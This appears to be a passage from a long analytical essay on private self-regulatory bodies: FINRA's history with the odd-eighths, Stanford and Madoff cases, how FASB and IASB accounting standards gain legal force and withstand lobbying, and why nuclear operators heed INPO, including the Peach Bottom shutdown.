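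Some of the reforms had begun before the settlement. In 1994 the NASD asked a committee under Warren Rudman, a former senator, to review its governance. On the committee's advice, it put regulation and the Nasdaq market into separate subsidiaries, NASD Regulation and the Nasdaq Stock Market, each with a board split equally between industry and non-industry members. It also gave non-industry members a majority on the parent board, and FINRA's by-laws still require that majority. The SEC then added its own conditions. Local committees lost their power to block charges, professional hearing officers took over disciplinary hearings, and the NASD had to build an audit trail recording each order from receipt to execution.

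Governance reform alone would not have restored price competition, so the SEC also wrote its own order-handling rules, which took effect in stages from January 20, 1997 (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb 2003). Dealers had to display customers' orders that were priced better than their own quotes, and Nasdaq's quotes began to include the prices that dealers posted on systems such as Instinet. Dealers could no longer quote the public one price while privately offering other professionals a better one.

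The SEC conceded that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market. Its staff had described many of the same habits in 1963, and it had held its stronger powers since 1975, but it opened a formal inquiry only after two professors published their analysis and the press reported on it. The convention was easier to expose than most misconduct because anyone with the quotes could have checked them.

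### How the NASD became FINRA

The NASD sold its stake in Nasdaq over several years after 2000. In 2006 the New York Stock Exchange became a company with outside shareholders, which made its role as a regulator of brokers more awkward. About 200 large firms belonged to both the exchange and the NASD, so they had two sets of examiners and two rulebooks to follow.

In 2007 the NASD merged with the parts of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms, enforced the rules and ran arbitration, forming FINRA. The merger required NASD members to approve new by-laws, under which each firm could vote only for the industry seats reserved for firms of its size, instead of for the whole board. The NASD paid each firm $35,000, which it described as an advance on the savings from the merger. At the end of 2008 FINRA had about 2,800 staff and oversaw 4,895 firms and about 665,000 brokers.

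### Stanford and Madoff

In December 2008 Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid earlier investors with later investors' money. In February 2009 the SEC shut down Allen Stanford's fraudulent sale of about $7.2 billion in certificates of deposit from his offshore bank. Both men had firms that belonged to FINRA.

FINRA's board asked four of its public governors to find out what its examiners had missed. Their lawyers read the files and interviewed staff but did not question the SEC or the firms. *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009) found that between 2003 and 2005 the NASD had received credible warnings about Stanford's certificates from at least five sources. In the most detailed, a five-page letter, the SEC's Fort Worth office explained why the bank could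 not be earning the returns it paid and described the program as a "possible fraudulent scheme".

Staff in the NASD's Dallas office cut their inquiry short because they doubted that offshore certificates were securities under federal law. The NASD fined Stanford's firm $10,000 over its advertising. The Dallas office did not send the SEC's letter to headquarters until December 2008, and examiners had no database that showed all the warnings together. Customers held about $1.5 billion of the certificates in October 2004, so most of the money came in after the SEC had begun to suspect fraud. The SEC could have investigated Stanford on its own, but it took more than three years after writing the letter to stop him.

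Madoff's case was harder, because FINRA had power over his brokerage but not over his investment advisory business, where the fraud took place. He kept the advisory business on a separate floor with its own bank accounts and left it out of the forms he sent to FINRA. FINRA or the NASD had examined the brokerage at least every other year for 20 years, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. Bowsher and colleagues found no sign that anyone had tipped off FINRA about Madoff.

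They did find clues that examiners had seen but not followed up. Madoff's firm made large, regular payments to Cohmad Securities, a related brokerage that shared its offices and brought him investors. After the SEC made his firm register as an investment adviser in 2006, he kept telling FINRA that he had no advisory business. The registration was in a database that FINRA ran for the SEC, but FINRA's own examiners had no direct access to it.

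Routine examinations relied almost entirely on what firms told FINRA. Bowsher and colleagues recommended checking firms' data against outside sources such as banks and auditors, and FINRA set up an office for fraud detection. They also wanted Congress to give FINRA power over investment advisers, which would have expanded the authority of the organization whose failings they were reviewing. The Madoff case supports that recommendation, but in the Stanford case FINRA already had enough warnings to act and did too little. A bill to put advisers under a body like FINRA stalled in Congress in 2012.

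The SEC also missed Madoff's fraud. A 2009 review by its inspector general found that the agency's examiners had never obtained his firm's trading records from an independent source. Doing so would probably have revealed that the trades were fictitious.

### Advisers with records

Frauds on this scale are rare. For everyday misconduct, the best evidence comes from FINRA's public database, BrokerCheck. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) uses it to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. The paper counts six of the database's 23 kinds of disclosure as misconduct, including criminal convictions, final regulatory penalties and customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award. It excludes complaints that the adviser had defeated or that were still pending.

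By this measure, 7.28 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and 0.6 percent acquired a new entry in any one year. If entries were distributed at random among advisers, about 2 percent of those with a record would have acquired another in the 3.6 years they typically stayed in the data, but 27 percent did. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend in a given year.

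Employers punished misconduct only to a limited extent. Nearly half of the advisers with a new misconduct entry on their record had left their firm by the following year, compared with 19 percent of other advisers. Of those who lost their jobs after misconduct, 44 percent found another in the industry within a year, typically at a firm that paid less and employed more people with misconduct records. At the brokerage Oppenheimer, more than one adviser in seven had such a record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA. Misconduct was also more common in counties with older and less educated residents.

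FINRA could keep many of these people out, since it decides who may work as a broker. It and its predecessors barred an average of 433 brokers a year between 2004 and 2008. If 0.6 percent of roughly 650,000 advisers acquire a new entry each year, that comes to about 4,000 people, so FINRA bars perhaps one for every nine. This comparison is rough because the periods differ and most entries do not merit a lifetime ban. Still, the repeat offenders show that neither employers nor FINRA reliably removed the brokers most likely to do harm again. The "restricted" label was meant to address this problem, but FINRA gave it to no firm in its first year.

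The study cannot show whether another regulator would have done better. Egan and colleagues had no comparable market without FINRA, and they found similar patterns among advisers registered with the SEC. Their measure also depends on detection, so a regulator that brought more cases and forced more disclosure would make its industry look more dishonest than one that did neither. Some firms may also settle weak complaints because fighting them costs more.

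### Abolish it or keep it?

Hoefer cites a September 2025 Washington Examiner article that called for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies, describing them as an "administrative state inside the administrative state". The article argued that opaque private organizations are using powers that belong to government. The odd-eighths affair is the strongest evidence for this view, because the NASD knew what its members were doing and left it to them to stop. Hoefer instead wants to keep the expertise in private hands and give the government the final say.

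If Congress abolished FINRA, its work would presumably pass to the SEC, which had its own warnings about Stanford and failed to act on them in time. Until 1983 the SEC directly regulated brokers who did not join the NASD, and it asked Congress to end the arrangement because the work took too many staff.

The SEC has concluded several times that self-regulation is worth keeping. Its staff reached that conclusion in 1963. In 1996, after seeing the odd-eighths evidence, the SEC still argued that industry people understand the business and can respond quickly, that self-regulation saves public money, and that private bodies can demand higher ethical standards than the law does. It added that these benefits depend on the private body staying fully informed about the market and investigating its own members. In 2004 it asked for public comment on alternatives, including regulating brokers directly,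 and then left the system in place. The SEC has its own interest in keeping self-regulation, since without FINRA it would need the money and staff to examine thousands of firms.

Each time, the federal government has kept the private body and taken a little more of the power. The Cato Institute calls this the "federalization" of self-regulation, and some critics think it defeats the purpose. Federalization has now reached the audit trail that the SEC made the NASD build after 1996. The Consolidated Audit Trail replaced that system, and a pending SEC proposal would put the new trail under the SEC's control.

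## How did private accounting standards gain public force, and how have they stood up to lobbying?

FASB cannot penalize companies itself, but publicly traded American companies follow its accounting standards because of a legal presumption. In 1938 the SEC announced that it would presume accounts to be misleading if they used methods without "substantial authoritative support", even if a footnote disclosed the method. In 1973 it added that FASB's standards had this support and that methods contrary to them did not.

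A company that departs from a FASB standard has therefore filed misleading accounts, and the SEC can reject the filing, make the company correct its profits or take it to court. The auditing profession's code of conduct also forbids auditors to approve accounts that depart materially from FASB's standards, except in the rare case where following the standard would mislead readers. The SEC does not accept annual accounts without a clean audit report.

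Unlike most FINRA rules, a FASB standard takes effect without the SEC's approval, because the SEC has recognized FASB in advance. The SEC can still override any standard or write one itself.

### Two boards that failed

The SEC could have written accounting rules from the start, but its commissioners narrowly chose to leave the work to accountants. From 1939 to 1959 a committee of the accountants' professional institute issued 51 bulletins. Its members served part-time while keeping their jobs, mostly in accounting firms, and often settled arguments by allowing several accounting methods. The institute replaced the committee in 1959 with the Accounting Principles Board, whose members were also part-time and included partners from the largest firms.

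The new board's first serious defeat was over a tax break. In 1962 Congress let companies deduct up to 7 percent of the price of new equipment from their tax bills, so a company that bought a machine for $1 million could save $70,000. It could add the $70,000 to its profit at once or, if the machine would last ten years, add $7,000 a year. That December the board told companies to spread the savings over the equipment's life.

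In 1962 the Accounting Principles Board said companies should spread the benefit of the new investment tax credit over the life of the assets they bought. Many companies wanted to record it all as profit immediately, and the Kennedy administration wanted the credit to look as generous as possible. Several of the largest accounting firms said they would not hold their clients to the board's opinion. In January 1963 the SEC announced that it would accept either method, and in 1964 the board gave in. When the board tried again in 1971, Congress used that year's tax law to bar anyone from requiring a company to use a particular method.

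The board depended on auditors and the SEC to enforce its opinions, but neither would. Auditors did not want to lose clients, and the SEC did not want a fight with the White House. In 1970 the board also weakened its rules on mergers after companies and large accounting firms attacked stricter drafts. The institute then asked a group led by Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, to design a replacement for the board.

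### The terms of recognition

FASB opened in 1973 with seven full-time members, who had to cut their ties with former employers. A separate body, the Financial Accounting Foundation, appointed them and raised FASB's funds. The SEC recognized FASB's standards that December but overruled one in 1978. FASB had told oil companies to treat the cost of a dry well as an immediate expense, and smaller exploration companies, whose profits would have dropped, fought the standard. The SEC let companies keep spreading the cost over time, and FASB suspended its requirement. The SEC (2003) has since said that it rarely refuses to accept a FASB standard.

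For its first 30 years, FASB relied on sales of its publications and on donations, many from accounting firms and companies that its standards affected. The trustees of the international standard-setter also asked for corporate donations, including $500,000 over five years from the energy company Enron. In an e-mail that Senate investigators published in 2002, Enron's auditor told a colleague that the company's chief accountant wanted to know whether the money would bring access to the people who made the rules.

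Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in late 2001, and Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 108 of the Act lists what a private standard-setter must do before the SEC may recognize its standards as "generally accepted":

- It must have trustees who serve the public interest, and most of them must not have worked for an accounting firm in the past two years.
- It must have procedures for dealing promptly with new problems, and must decide by majority vote.
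- It must consider whether its standards are up to date and how far they should converge with international ones.
- It must take its money from a compulsory fee, which section 109 creates.

The limit on trustees applies to people from accounting firms but not to people from the companies whose accounts the standards govern. Yet most of the pressure on FASB has come from companies, both before and since Congress set the limit. Congress's concern about accounting firms is understandable, because Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had just failed.

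The SEC confirmed in April 2003 that FASB met these conditions. It expected the foundation to notify the SEC before appointing a board member or trustee and to consider the SEC's views. It also expected FASB to take up problems that SEC staff referred to it. The SEC said it would not dictate the outcome of a project as long as the result protected investors. The Act lets the SEC recognize more than one standard-setter, so FASB has no legal monopoly.

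Under section 109, every public company pays a share of the fee in proportion to its market value. In 2024, according to CFO Dive (2026), 8,706 companies paid a total of $42.9 million, or about $4,900 each on average. The 2026 fee is about $29 million, 11 percent less than the year before, and goes toward a FASB budget of $55.3 million. Publishing and investment income cover most of the rest. A company that dislikes a standard can no longer respond by withholding donations, but the SEC reviews the fee every year, so anyone who can influence that review can still threaten FASB's income.

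### How the international standards become law

The IASB began work in London in 2001 without the backing of any single government. Its International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) have legal force only where a country grants it. More than 140 jurisdictions require them for most listed companies. Australia and Canada issue them as national standards, Japan lets its companies choose them, and the United States accepts them only from foreign companies.

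In 2002 the European Union required its listed companies to use IFRS from 2005, but only in the form that the EU endorses. A private advisory group first advises on each new standard. A committee of member states then votes on it, and the European Parliament and the Council of ministers can object within a set period. If neither objects, the European Commission publishes the standard as an EU regulation. Companies are therefore following an EU law that anyone can read for free. This avoids the problem behind some EU court cases, which concerned private standards that people had to buy.

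The EU can also leave out parts of a standard. In 2004, after French banks and President Jacques Chirac objected to IAS 39, the IASB's standard on financial instruments, the Commission endorsed it without two passages. One let companies choose to record almost any financial asset or debt at its current market value. The IASB narrowed that option in 2005, and the EU then accepted it. The other limited how banks could account for hedges on customers' deposits, and the EU still leaves it out.

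A carve-out makes European accounts less comparable with those of other countries, which defeats much of the purpose of common standards. The EU has therefore seldom used carve-outs, but the IASB must take the threat seriously because Europe was its first large user and remains one of its main funders.

The trustees of the IFRS Foundation, the IASB's parent body, oversee the IASB. They appoint its members and raise its money, and one of their committees checks that it consults properly. Since 2009, a Monitoring Board of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, has overseen the trustees. It approves their appointments, including that of their next chair, Steven Maijoor, in 2026 (IFRS Foundation, 2026), but has no vote on the standards.

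### Employee stock options, 1993 to 2004

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy shares in the future at a price fixed today. Suppose a company whose shares trade at $50 gives its managers options to buy 100,000 shares at $50 within the next five years. If the share price typically moves by 30 percent a year and interest rates are 3 percent, the standard pricing formula values each option at about $16, so the company has paid its managers about $1.6 million. Under a 1972 rule, however, the company recorded as its cost only the gap between the market price and the fixed price on the day of the grant, which here is zero. Technology companies paid much of their staff this way and so reported higher profits.

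In June 1993 FASB proposed that companies record the estimated value of stock options as an expense. For example, options worth $1.6 million that managers earned over four years would reduce profit by $400,000 a year. Technology companies argued that the value was too uncertain to measure and that the change would make it harder for start-ups to raise money and hire people. Their employees rallied against the plan in San Jose. The six largest accounting firms, whose clients would have reported lower profits, also opposed it.

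The companies took their case to Congress. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution, sponsored by Senator Joseph Lieberman, that urged FASB to drop the proposal. That autumn Lieberman introduced a bill to require an SEC vote on every new FASB standard. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, then advised FASB to back down, and it did in December. Its 1995 standard encouraged companies to record the expense but let them disclose the amount in a footnote instead. Almost none recorded it. Levitt wrote in his 2002 book *Take On the Street* that this advice was his biggest mistake at the SEC.

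After Enron, some large companies, including Coca-Cola, began to record stock options as an expense voluntarily, and the IASB made this compulsory in February 2004. FASB proposed the same rule a month later. In July 2004 the House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 for a bill that would have limited the expense to options granted to a company's five highest-paid executives. It would also have required companies to assume that their share price would never fluctuate, which would have cut the value of the option in the example from $16 to about $7. Richard Shelby, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, opposed the bill, and the Senate never voted on it. FASB issued its standard in December 2004. The SEC supported it but gave companies a few more months to comply.

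The lobbyists used much the same arguments in 2004 as in 1994, and the House sided with them. FASB had a guaranteed income by then, but it's hard to say how much that mattered, because investors were also angrier, hundreds of companies had already switched, and FASB could point to the international rule. It probably mattered more that the SEC backed FASB in 2004, whereas in 1994 the SEC's chairman had asked FASB to give way.

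### The crisis amendments of October 2008 and April 2009

Fair-value accounting records an asset at the price it would bring in an orderly sale today. During the financial crisis, the market for many mortgage securities froze, and banks had to report large losses on assets they said they did not intend to sell.

European banks complained first about IAS 39. The standard required them to carry securities held for trading at fair value and deduct every loss from profit, and it did not let them move a security out of that category. FASB's rules allowed such moves in rare circumstances. In early October 2008 the leaders of the EU's largest countries, and then its finance ministers, called for European banks to have the same freedom. The Commission prepared to drop the relevant part of IAS 39 from the EU's rules if the IASB did not act within days.

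The trustees let the IASB skip public consultation, and on October 13 it issued an amendment that allowed banks to move assets out of the trading category. Banks that acted by the end of the month could backdate the move to July 1. The Commission made the amendment law two days later. David Tweedie, who chaired the IASB, told British MPs that he had come close to resigning.

Deutsche Bank used the amendment to improve its third-quarter pre-tax result by €845 million, turning a loss of about €750 million into a reported profit of €93 million. A 2011 study of 219 European banks by the accounting researcher Peter Fiechter found that about a third had used the option, which raised their reported profits and capital. The demand for equal treatment with American banks was reasonable, but backdating was much harder to defend because it let banks decide in October, when they knew how far prices had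 fallen, which losses to remove from the summer's results.

American banks wanted relief too. The October 2008 bailout law restated the SEC's power to suspend FASB's fair-value standard and required it to study the standard. In December, SEC staff advised against suspension and concluded that fair-value accounting had played no meaningful part in that year's bank failures. The banks then turned to Congress. According to the Wall Street Journal, 31 financial firms and trade groups formed a coalition and spent $27.6 million in the first quarter of 2009 on lobbying over this and other issues.

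At a House subcommittee hearing on March 12, 2009, the subcommittee's chairman, Paul Kanjorski, warned FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, that Congress would act if FASB did not. Herz agreed to produce new guidance within three weeks. FASB published proposals within days, gave the public about two weeks to comment, and voted on April 2. The two main changes gave banks more room to disregard prices from distressed sales when estimating fair value and let them keep part of a loss out of profit.

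Suppose a bank paid $100 for a bond that now trades at $60, and expects to lose $10 because some borrowers will never pay. Under the old rule, if the bank could not show that it would hold the bond until the price recovered, it deducted the full $40 from profit. Under the new rule, a bank that did not plan to sell deducted $10 and reported the other $30 separately, as a reduction in shareholders' equity. Regulators at the time ignored that kind of reduction when they calculated a bank's capital, so the change also made the bank look safer. FASB adopted it by three votes to two.

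The bankers had a serious argument, since a bond's price in a panic may be a poor guide to what it will eventually pay. The two dissenters and many investors thought the change hid losses that readers of the accounts needed to see. *Did Fair-Value Accounting Contribute to the Financial Crisis?* (2010), by Christian Laux and Christian Leuz, reviewed the evidence and found little sign that fair-value accounting had made the crisis much worse. Under Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, the banks' intent and the shift in policy are both clear, but people still disagree about what the public interest required.

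Banks and politicians also used each board's rules to put pressure on the other. In 2008 Europeans demanded the treatment that American rules allowed, and in 2009 European ministers pressed the IASB to match FASB's concessions. The IASB published the first part of a replacement for IAS 39 that November, but the EU did not endorse the replacement until 2016. In 2010 FASB proposed to carry ordinary bank loans at fair value too. It received thousands of letters, most of them hostile, and dropped the idea in January 2011.

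### Influence that draws less attention

Most accounting standards never reach a congressional hearing. In *Political Standards* (2015), the accounting scholar Karthik Ramanna calls standard-setting a "thin political market". Company managers and auditors understand the rules and gain directly from changing them. The public loses from those changes but rarely notices, and almost nobody outside the industry has the expertise to object.

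His main case is goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a company above the value of its identifiable assets minus its debts. If a company pays $10 billion for a business with net assets of $4 billion, it records $6 billion of goodwill. In 1999 FASB proposed to abolish a method of accounting for mergers that let buyers avoid recording goodwill. It also proposed that companies write off goodwill over no more than 20 years, which in this example would reduce profit by at least $300 million a year. Companies protested, and members of Congress held hearings.

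In 2001 FASB abolished the old method, but it also dropped the yearly charge. Companies now write goodwill down only when their managers estimate that its value has fallen. Ramanna (2008) found that firms that supported the new test were linked by political donations to the members of Congress who had pressed FASB over mergers. Support was also stronger among firms whose structure would give managers more freedom in the estimates. Donations cannot prove that a deal took place, and some investors also considered the yearly charge meaningless.

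Managers' use of this freedom is easier to observe. Ramanna and Ross Watts (2012) studied companies whose stock market value had been below their book value (assets minus debts) for two years running, a strong sign that their goodwill had lost value. More than two-thirds wrote off none of it. Ramanna and Watts found no evidence that these managers knew good news that the market did not. Managers were more likely to avoid a write-off when it would have hurt their pay or reputation.

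Board members' backgrounds also seem to affect the standards they propose. Abigail Allen and Ramanna (2013) used comment letters from the largest accounting firms to assess the standards that FASB proposed from its founding into the 2000s. Members who had worked in financial services were more likely to propose standards that the firms considered more relevant to investors but less reliable, partly because those members favored fair value. FASB has had only a few dozen members, so one person could sway the result, but the finding held when Allen and Ramanna left out any one of them.

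This influence resembles Kwak's cultural capture, since nobody has to lobby a board member who already thinks market values are best. It can also work against the industry in a particular dispute, because banks attacked fair value in 2009. FASB still recruits from the companies that apply its standards, most recently Brent Woodford of Disney (Umesh 2026, *FAF appoints Disney executive Brent Woodford to FASB*). The IASB has recently recruited from government. Its new chair, Sam Woods, ran the British bank regulator, and Steven Maijoor, also appointed to a top role at the IFRS Foundation, used to chair the EU's securities regulator (ESG Post, *IFRS Foundation appoints Steven Maijoor and Sam Woods to top leadership roles*).

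International standard-setting adds competition between countries. *The New Global Rulers* (2011), by Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, surveyed companies in the United States, Britain, France and Germany about their influence on private global standards. In accounting, American and British companies tended to hear about proposals earlier and to have more success in changing them. Büthe and Mattli attribute this to how well each country's institutions fit with the international ones. American companies had spent decades dealing with FASB, a single national board that works much as the IASB does, while France and Germany had no comparable private body until the late 1990s. For product standards, European companies had the advantage, because American product standard-setting is split among hundreds of competing organizations and Europe's is not.

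The survey relied on companies' reports of their own success, which they may overrate or prefer to play down. Still, the pattern reversed between the two fields, which is hard to explain by American economic power alone. The reversal also suggests that a global private body can be formally open to everyone and still favor those who learn of its plans first.

### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

In December 2023 FASB required companies to disclose more about their income taxes, including each jurisdiction that receives 5 percent or more of the total they pay. Investors supported the standard. Business groups opposed it, and 15 Republican members of the House had asked FASB to withdraw the plan, arguing that it would reveal American companies' tax strategies to foreign competitors.

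In July 2025, House Republicans proposed a spending bill that would have barred the SEC from approving FASB's budget until FASB withdrew its tax disclosure standard (Bloomberg Government, *GOP Targets Accounting Board Funds Over Tax Disclosure Rules*, 2025). Congress does not directly control FASB's money, but it controls the SEC's spending, and FASB could not collect its compulsory fee without the SEC's yearly review. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor, told CFO Dive that the threat was "unprecedented" and that the nearest comparison he could recall was the fight over stock options.

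FASB kept the standard. The spending law of November 2025 did not include the provision, and *House GOP Calls for IRS, SEC Funding Cuts* (Flook and Leddy, 2026) reports that negotiators removed it from the final fiscal 2026 budget. The House committee did not revive it in its 2027 bill. By then companies had begun to publish the new figures, which made a reversal less useful to them. FASB's chair, Richard Jones, had declined to say whether the board would withdraw a standard under serious pressure.

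The SEC has been pressing FASB more quietly. Its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, asked for stronger cost-benefit analysis in December 2025 (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC’s Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments*, 2025). SEC officials also wanted companies to be able to contribute at the start of a project, according to Accounting Today's *SEC aims to renew global coordination of accounting, auditing standards*. That could make standards more workable, but it would also give companies more influence at the stage outsiders notice least. In May 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of every quarter. He publicly encouraged FASB to consider changing its interim reporting standards to match his aims.

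Atkins has been blunter with the IASB. In a September 2025 speech in Paris, which Thomson Reuters reported, he warned that if the IASB did not receive full and stable funding, the SEC might review its 2007 decision to let foreign companies file IFRS accounts without a reconciliation. A reconciliation converts the main figures to American rules. Hohl put the market value of foreign companies listed in the United States at more than $14 trillion, about three-quarters of it in companies that use IFRS.

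Atkins objected to the IASB's remit as well as its money. In 2021 the IFRS Foundation set up a second board, the International Sustainability Standards Board, to write standards for reporting on climate and similar risks. Atkins wanted the foundation to put accounting first. Romanek's *SEC Chair Atkins Urges IFRS Foundation to Forego ISSB Support* quotes his objection to standards serving as a "backdoor" for political or social goals. The foundation lost $2.7 million in 2024, according to Accounting Today.

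The IASB's funding problem is real, whatever one thinks of the sustainability board. The IASB has no equivalent of section 109 and relies on contributions that it must negotiate country by country, and on income from publications and licenses. Bloomberg Law's *EU Urged to Boost Funding for Global Accounting Standard-Setter* (2026) reports that the trustees' chair, Erkki Liikanen, told the European Parliament in March that EU funding had not kept up with inflation. The SEC can threaten the IASB over its finances, but American companies pay the IASB no compulsory fee.

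In August 2026 the trustees approved a five-year plan (IFRS Foundation 2026). They will ask investors and others who benefit from the standards to contribute, and they will charge more effectively for licenses. They also expect to cut each board to 10 members from 2028. The IASB, the accounting board, will draw on its reserves until the new contributions arrive. The sustainability board already has enough money, some of it from philanthropies, to carry out its plans through 2031. Neither arrangement gives the foundation an income that does not depend on whether the people paying it like the standards, which FASB has had since 2003.

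## Why did US nuclear operators obey INPO, which has no legal power over them?

INPO's standards carry no legal presumption like the one the SEC gives FASB's. INPO issues no regulations, as GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) notes, yet every US utility with a nuclear plant has joined.

The reason goes back to March 28, 1979, when a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments, concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, had made nearly the same mistake in September 1977. Their reactor was running at low power, so the mistake did no serious damage, and nobody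 warned the crew at Three Mile Island.

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1979 it called for stricter government standards and also urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". INPO opened that December, but the utilities had started work on it before the commission reported. According to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026), they created the institute without federal direction, and the commission then endorsed it as a suitable body for the job. However, they did so while the federal government was deciding what to do about them.

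### How INPO inspects a plant

The fullest public description comes from the national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011). INPO then evaluated each of 66 nuclear sites every two years:

1. INPO put together a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third were peers borrowed for that one visit, never from the utility under inspection.
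2. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site. It watched people at work, tested control-room crews on a simulator, and looked at maintenance, engineering and how the plant learned from its own mistakes.
3. It spent another week or two writing the report, and the plant replied with a plan for fixing each problem.
4. INPO gave the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5.
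5. Each November, at a conference for chief executives, INPO's president took them into a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

INPO gave about 40 percent of sites a 1, its top rating, and 10 to 15 percent a 3 or 4. It avoids checklists because it wants plants to perform well above the legal minimum, so it sets objectives and lets each utility decide how to meet them.

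INPO also tries to prevent a repeat of the communication failure that preceded Three Mile Island. It screens reports of mishaps, picks out those that could recur elsewhere and sends an analysis to every member. In June 1989, for example, an electrical fault at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina led a maintenance crew to place a cable wrongly. Two pumps lost power, and the plant had to shut down the reactor. INPO sent its analysis to the industry that September.

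INPO's inspectors now rely on data as well as visits. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, says all stations report the same data to INPO, which sorts them into four levels of attention. Nearly 70 percent of stations are at the lowest level, and INPO wants 90 percent there by 2030. Its members pay for its staff of about 300 and 60 people on loan, and its board is made up of utility chief executives.

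INPO's board has an industry majority, which is a warning sign by the standards of the earlier cases. The NASD's board had one too, and its dealer committees protected dealers' spreads. But INPO's members have a stronger reason than the NASD's dealers did to want their own inspectors to be strict.

### Hostages of each other

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the policy scholar Joseph Rees, is the main account of why operators obeyed INPO, and it draws on well over a hundred interviews. The title describes how operators came to see their position after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They believed that an accident at the worst-run plant could close all the others, however good they were. This had already happened in part. Within weeks of Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had the other American reactors from the same manufacturer shut down for changes, and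 it stopped licensing new plants for about a year.

Most utilities in the 1980s were local monopolies whose prices the states regulated, so they lost nothing by telling one another how to run a plant better, and they had a good deal to lose if one of them ran its plant badly. A securities firm, by contrast, may even gain customers when a rival cheats its own. The nuclear industry was also small. Only 26 companies operated American reactors in 2011, so their chief executives could all meet in one room and would see one another again the next year. Michael Morris, who ran the utility American Electric Power, told Claims Journal in 2010 that when INPO's chief executive calls, "you call him back immediately".

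Rees called this communitarian regulation, in which members of a close-knit industry hold one another to a shared idea of responsible conduct. Many of INPO's early staff, including its first president, came from the Navy's nuclear submarine program and brought its discipline with them.

Financial incentives reinforced the peer pressure. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner must contribute if liability claims from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's own insurance. The maximum contribution was $5 million per reactor in 1979 and is now more than $150 million. Utilities also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which pays for damage to a plant and for replacement electricity while it is shut. By 1984 NEIL required access to INPO's evaluation reports as a condition of cover. The NRC requires plants to carry property insurance, so a condition set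 by the industry's main insurer is close to mandatory. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers also use INPO's practices to help decide whether to cover a reactor and at what premium.

The last source of pressure was the NRC, which could close a plant. INPO had agreed to tell the NRC about serious problems that a utility did not report itself, so a utility that ignored INPO could expect the NRC to intervene. Rees regarded this threat as essential to INPO's influence, although his book is mainly about the industry's own efforts.

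### Peach Bottom

The best evidence on which of these pressures mattered is a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote on January 11, 1988 about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Pate marked it private and confidential, but the president of the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric, forwarded it with its attachments to the NRC (Austin 1988), and it ended up in the NRC's public files.

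In December 1984 INPO's inspectors told Philadelphia Electric's top executives that performance at Peach Bottom was declining and that managers throughout the plant were unwilling to confront poor work. A year later INPO gave the plant a 5, and Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low". In April 1986 Pate met Everett and Austin privately after operators had mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. The company had not trained its operators on similar errors at other plants, although INPO's incident reports were meant for that purpose.

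None of this worked. Pate described Philadelphia Electric's managers as defensive, and the NRC used the same word in a critical report that June. The NRC's chairman met Everett in November 1986. INPO's inspectors saw some improvement that autumn and raised the grade to 4.

The oil spill commission understood an INPO grade of 5 to mean that a plant would shut down, but Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after getting one. It stopped because six General Electric engineers went to the NRC. Philadelphia Electric had hired them in late 1986 to make its control-room crews more professional, and they had told the company that operators were sleeping on duty, without result. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered both reactors shut because it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run them safely, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's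 Plan for Restart* (1988).

INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. At Everett's request, it formed a five-person industry panel to advise on recovery. The company's plan put most of the blame on the operators. In August 1987, Pate told a committee of the company's board that the real problem was at headquarters and that improvements would not last. Two weeks later, the NRC's commissioners heard the company's version at a public meeting and rejected it. An NRC spokesman said the chairman's rebuke was the strongest he had heard from him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987).

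The company still resisted. INPO gave the plant another 5 that autumn. When INPO finished inspecting headquarters in October, Everett asked why it was telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganized. In December the company refused to let INPO read the interviews from its internal investigation, and Pate had to insist. The interviews showed that the misconduct was worse than the company had admitted. On one reported occasion everyone in the control room was asleep. Operators played video games and had rubber-band fights there, and crews treated written procedures as suggestions.

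Pate then wrote his letter to the board's committee, bypassing Everett. He pointed out that the company had disciplined operators and plant managers but nobody at headquarters, and he recommended bringing in enough outsiders to change how the company was run. He also asked Philadelphia Electric to send the letter to NEIL, to the utilities that owned shares in the plant and to the NRC's chairman.

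Austin told the NRC that the letter raised "no new substantive issues", though he accepted that senior management was responsible. Everett signed the company's restart plan as chief executive in February, but he and Austin both left their posts that year. Joseph Paquette, the new chairman and chief executive, introduced himself at the company's next progress briefing to the commissioners. The first reactor restarted in 1989.

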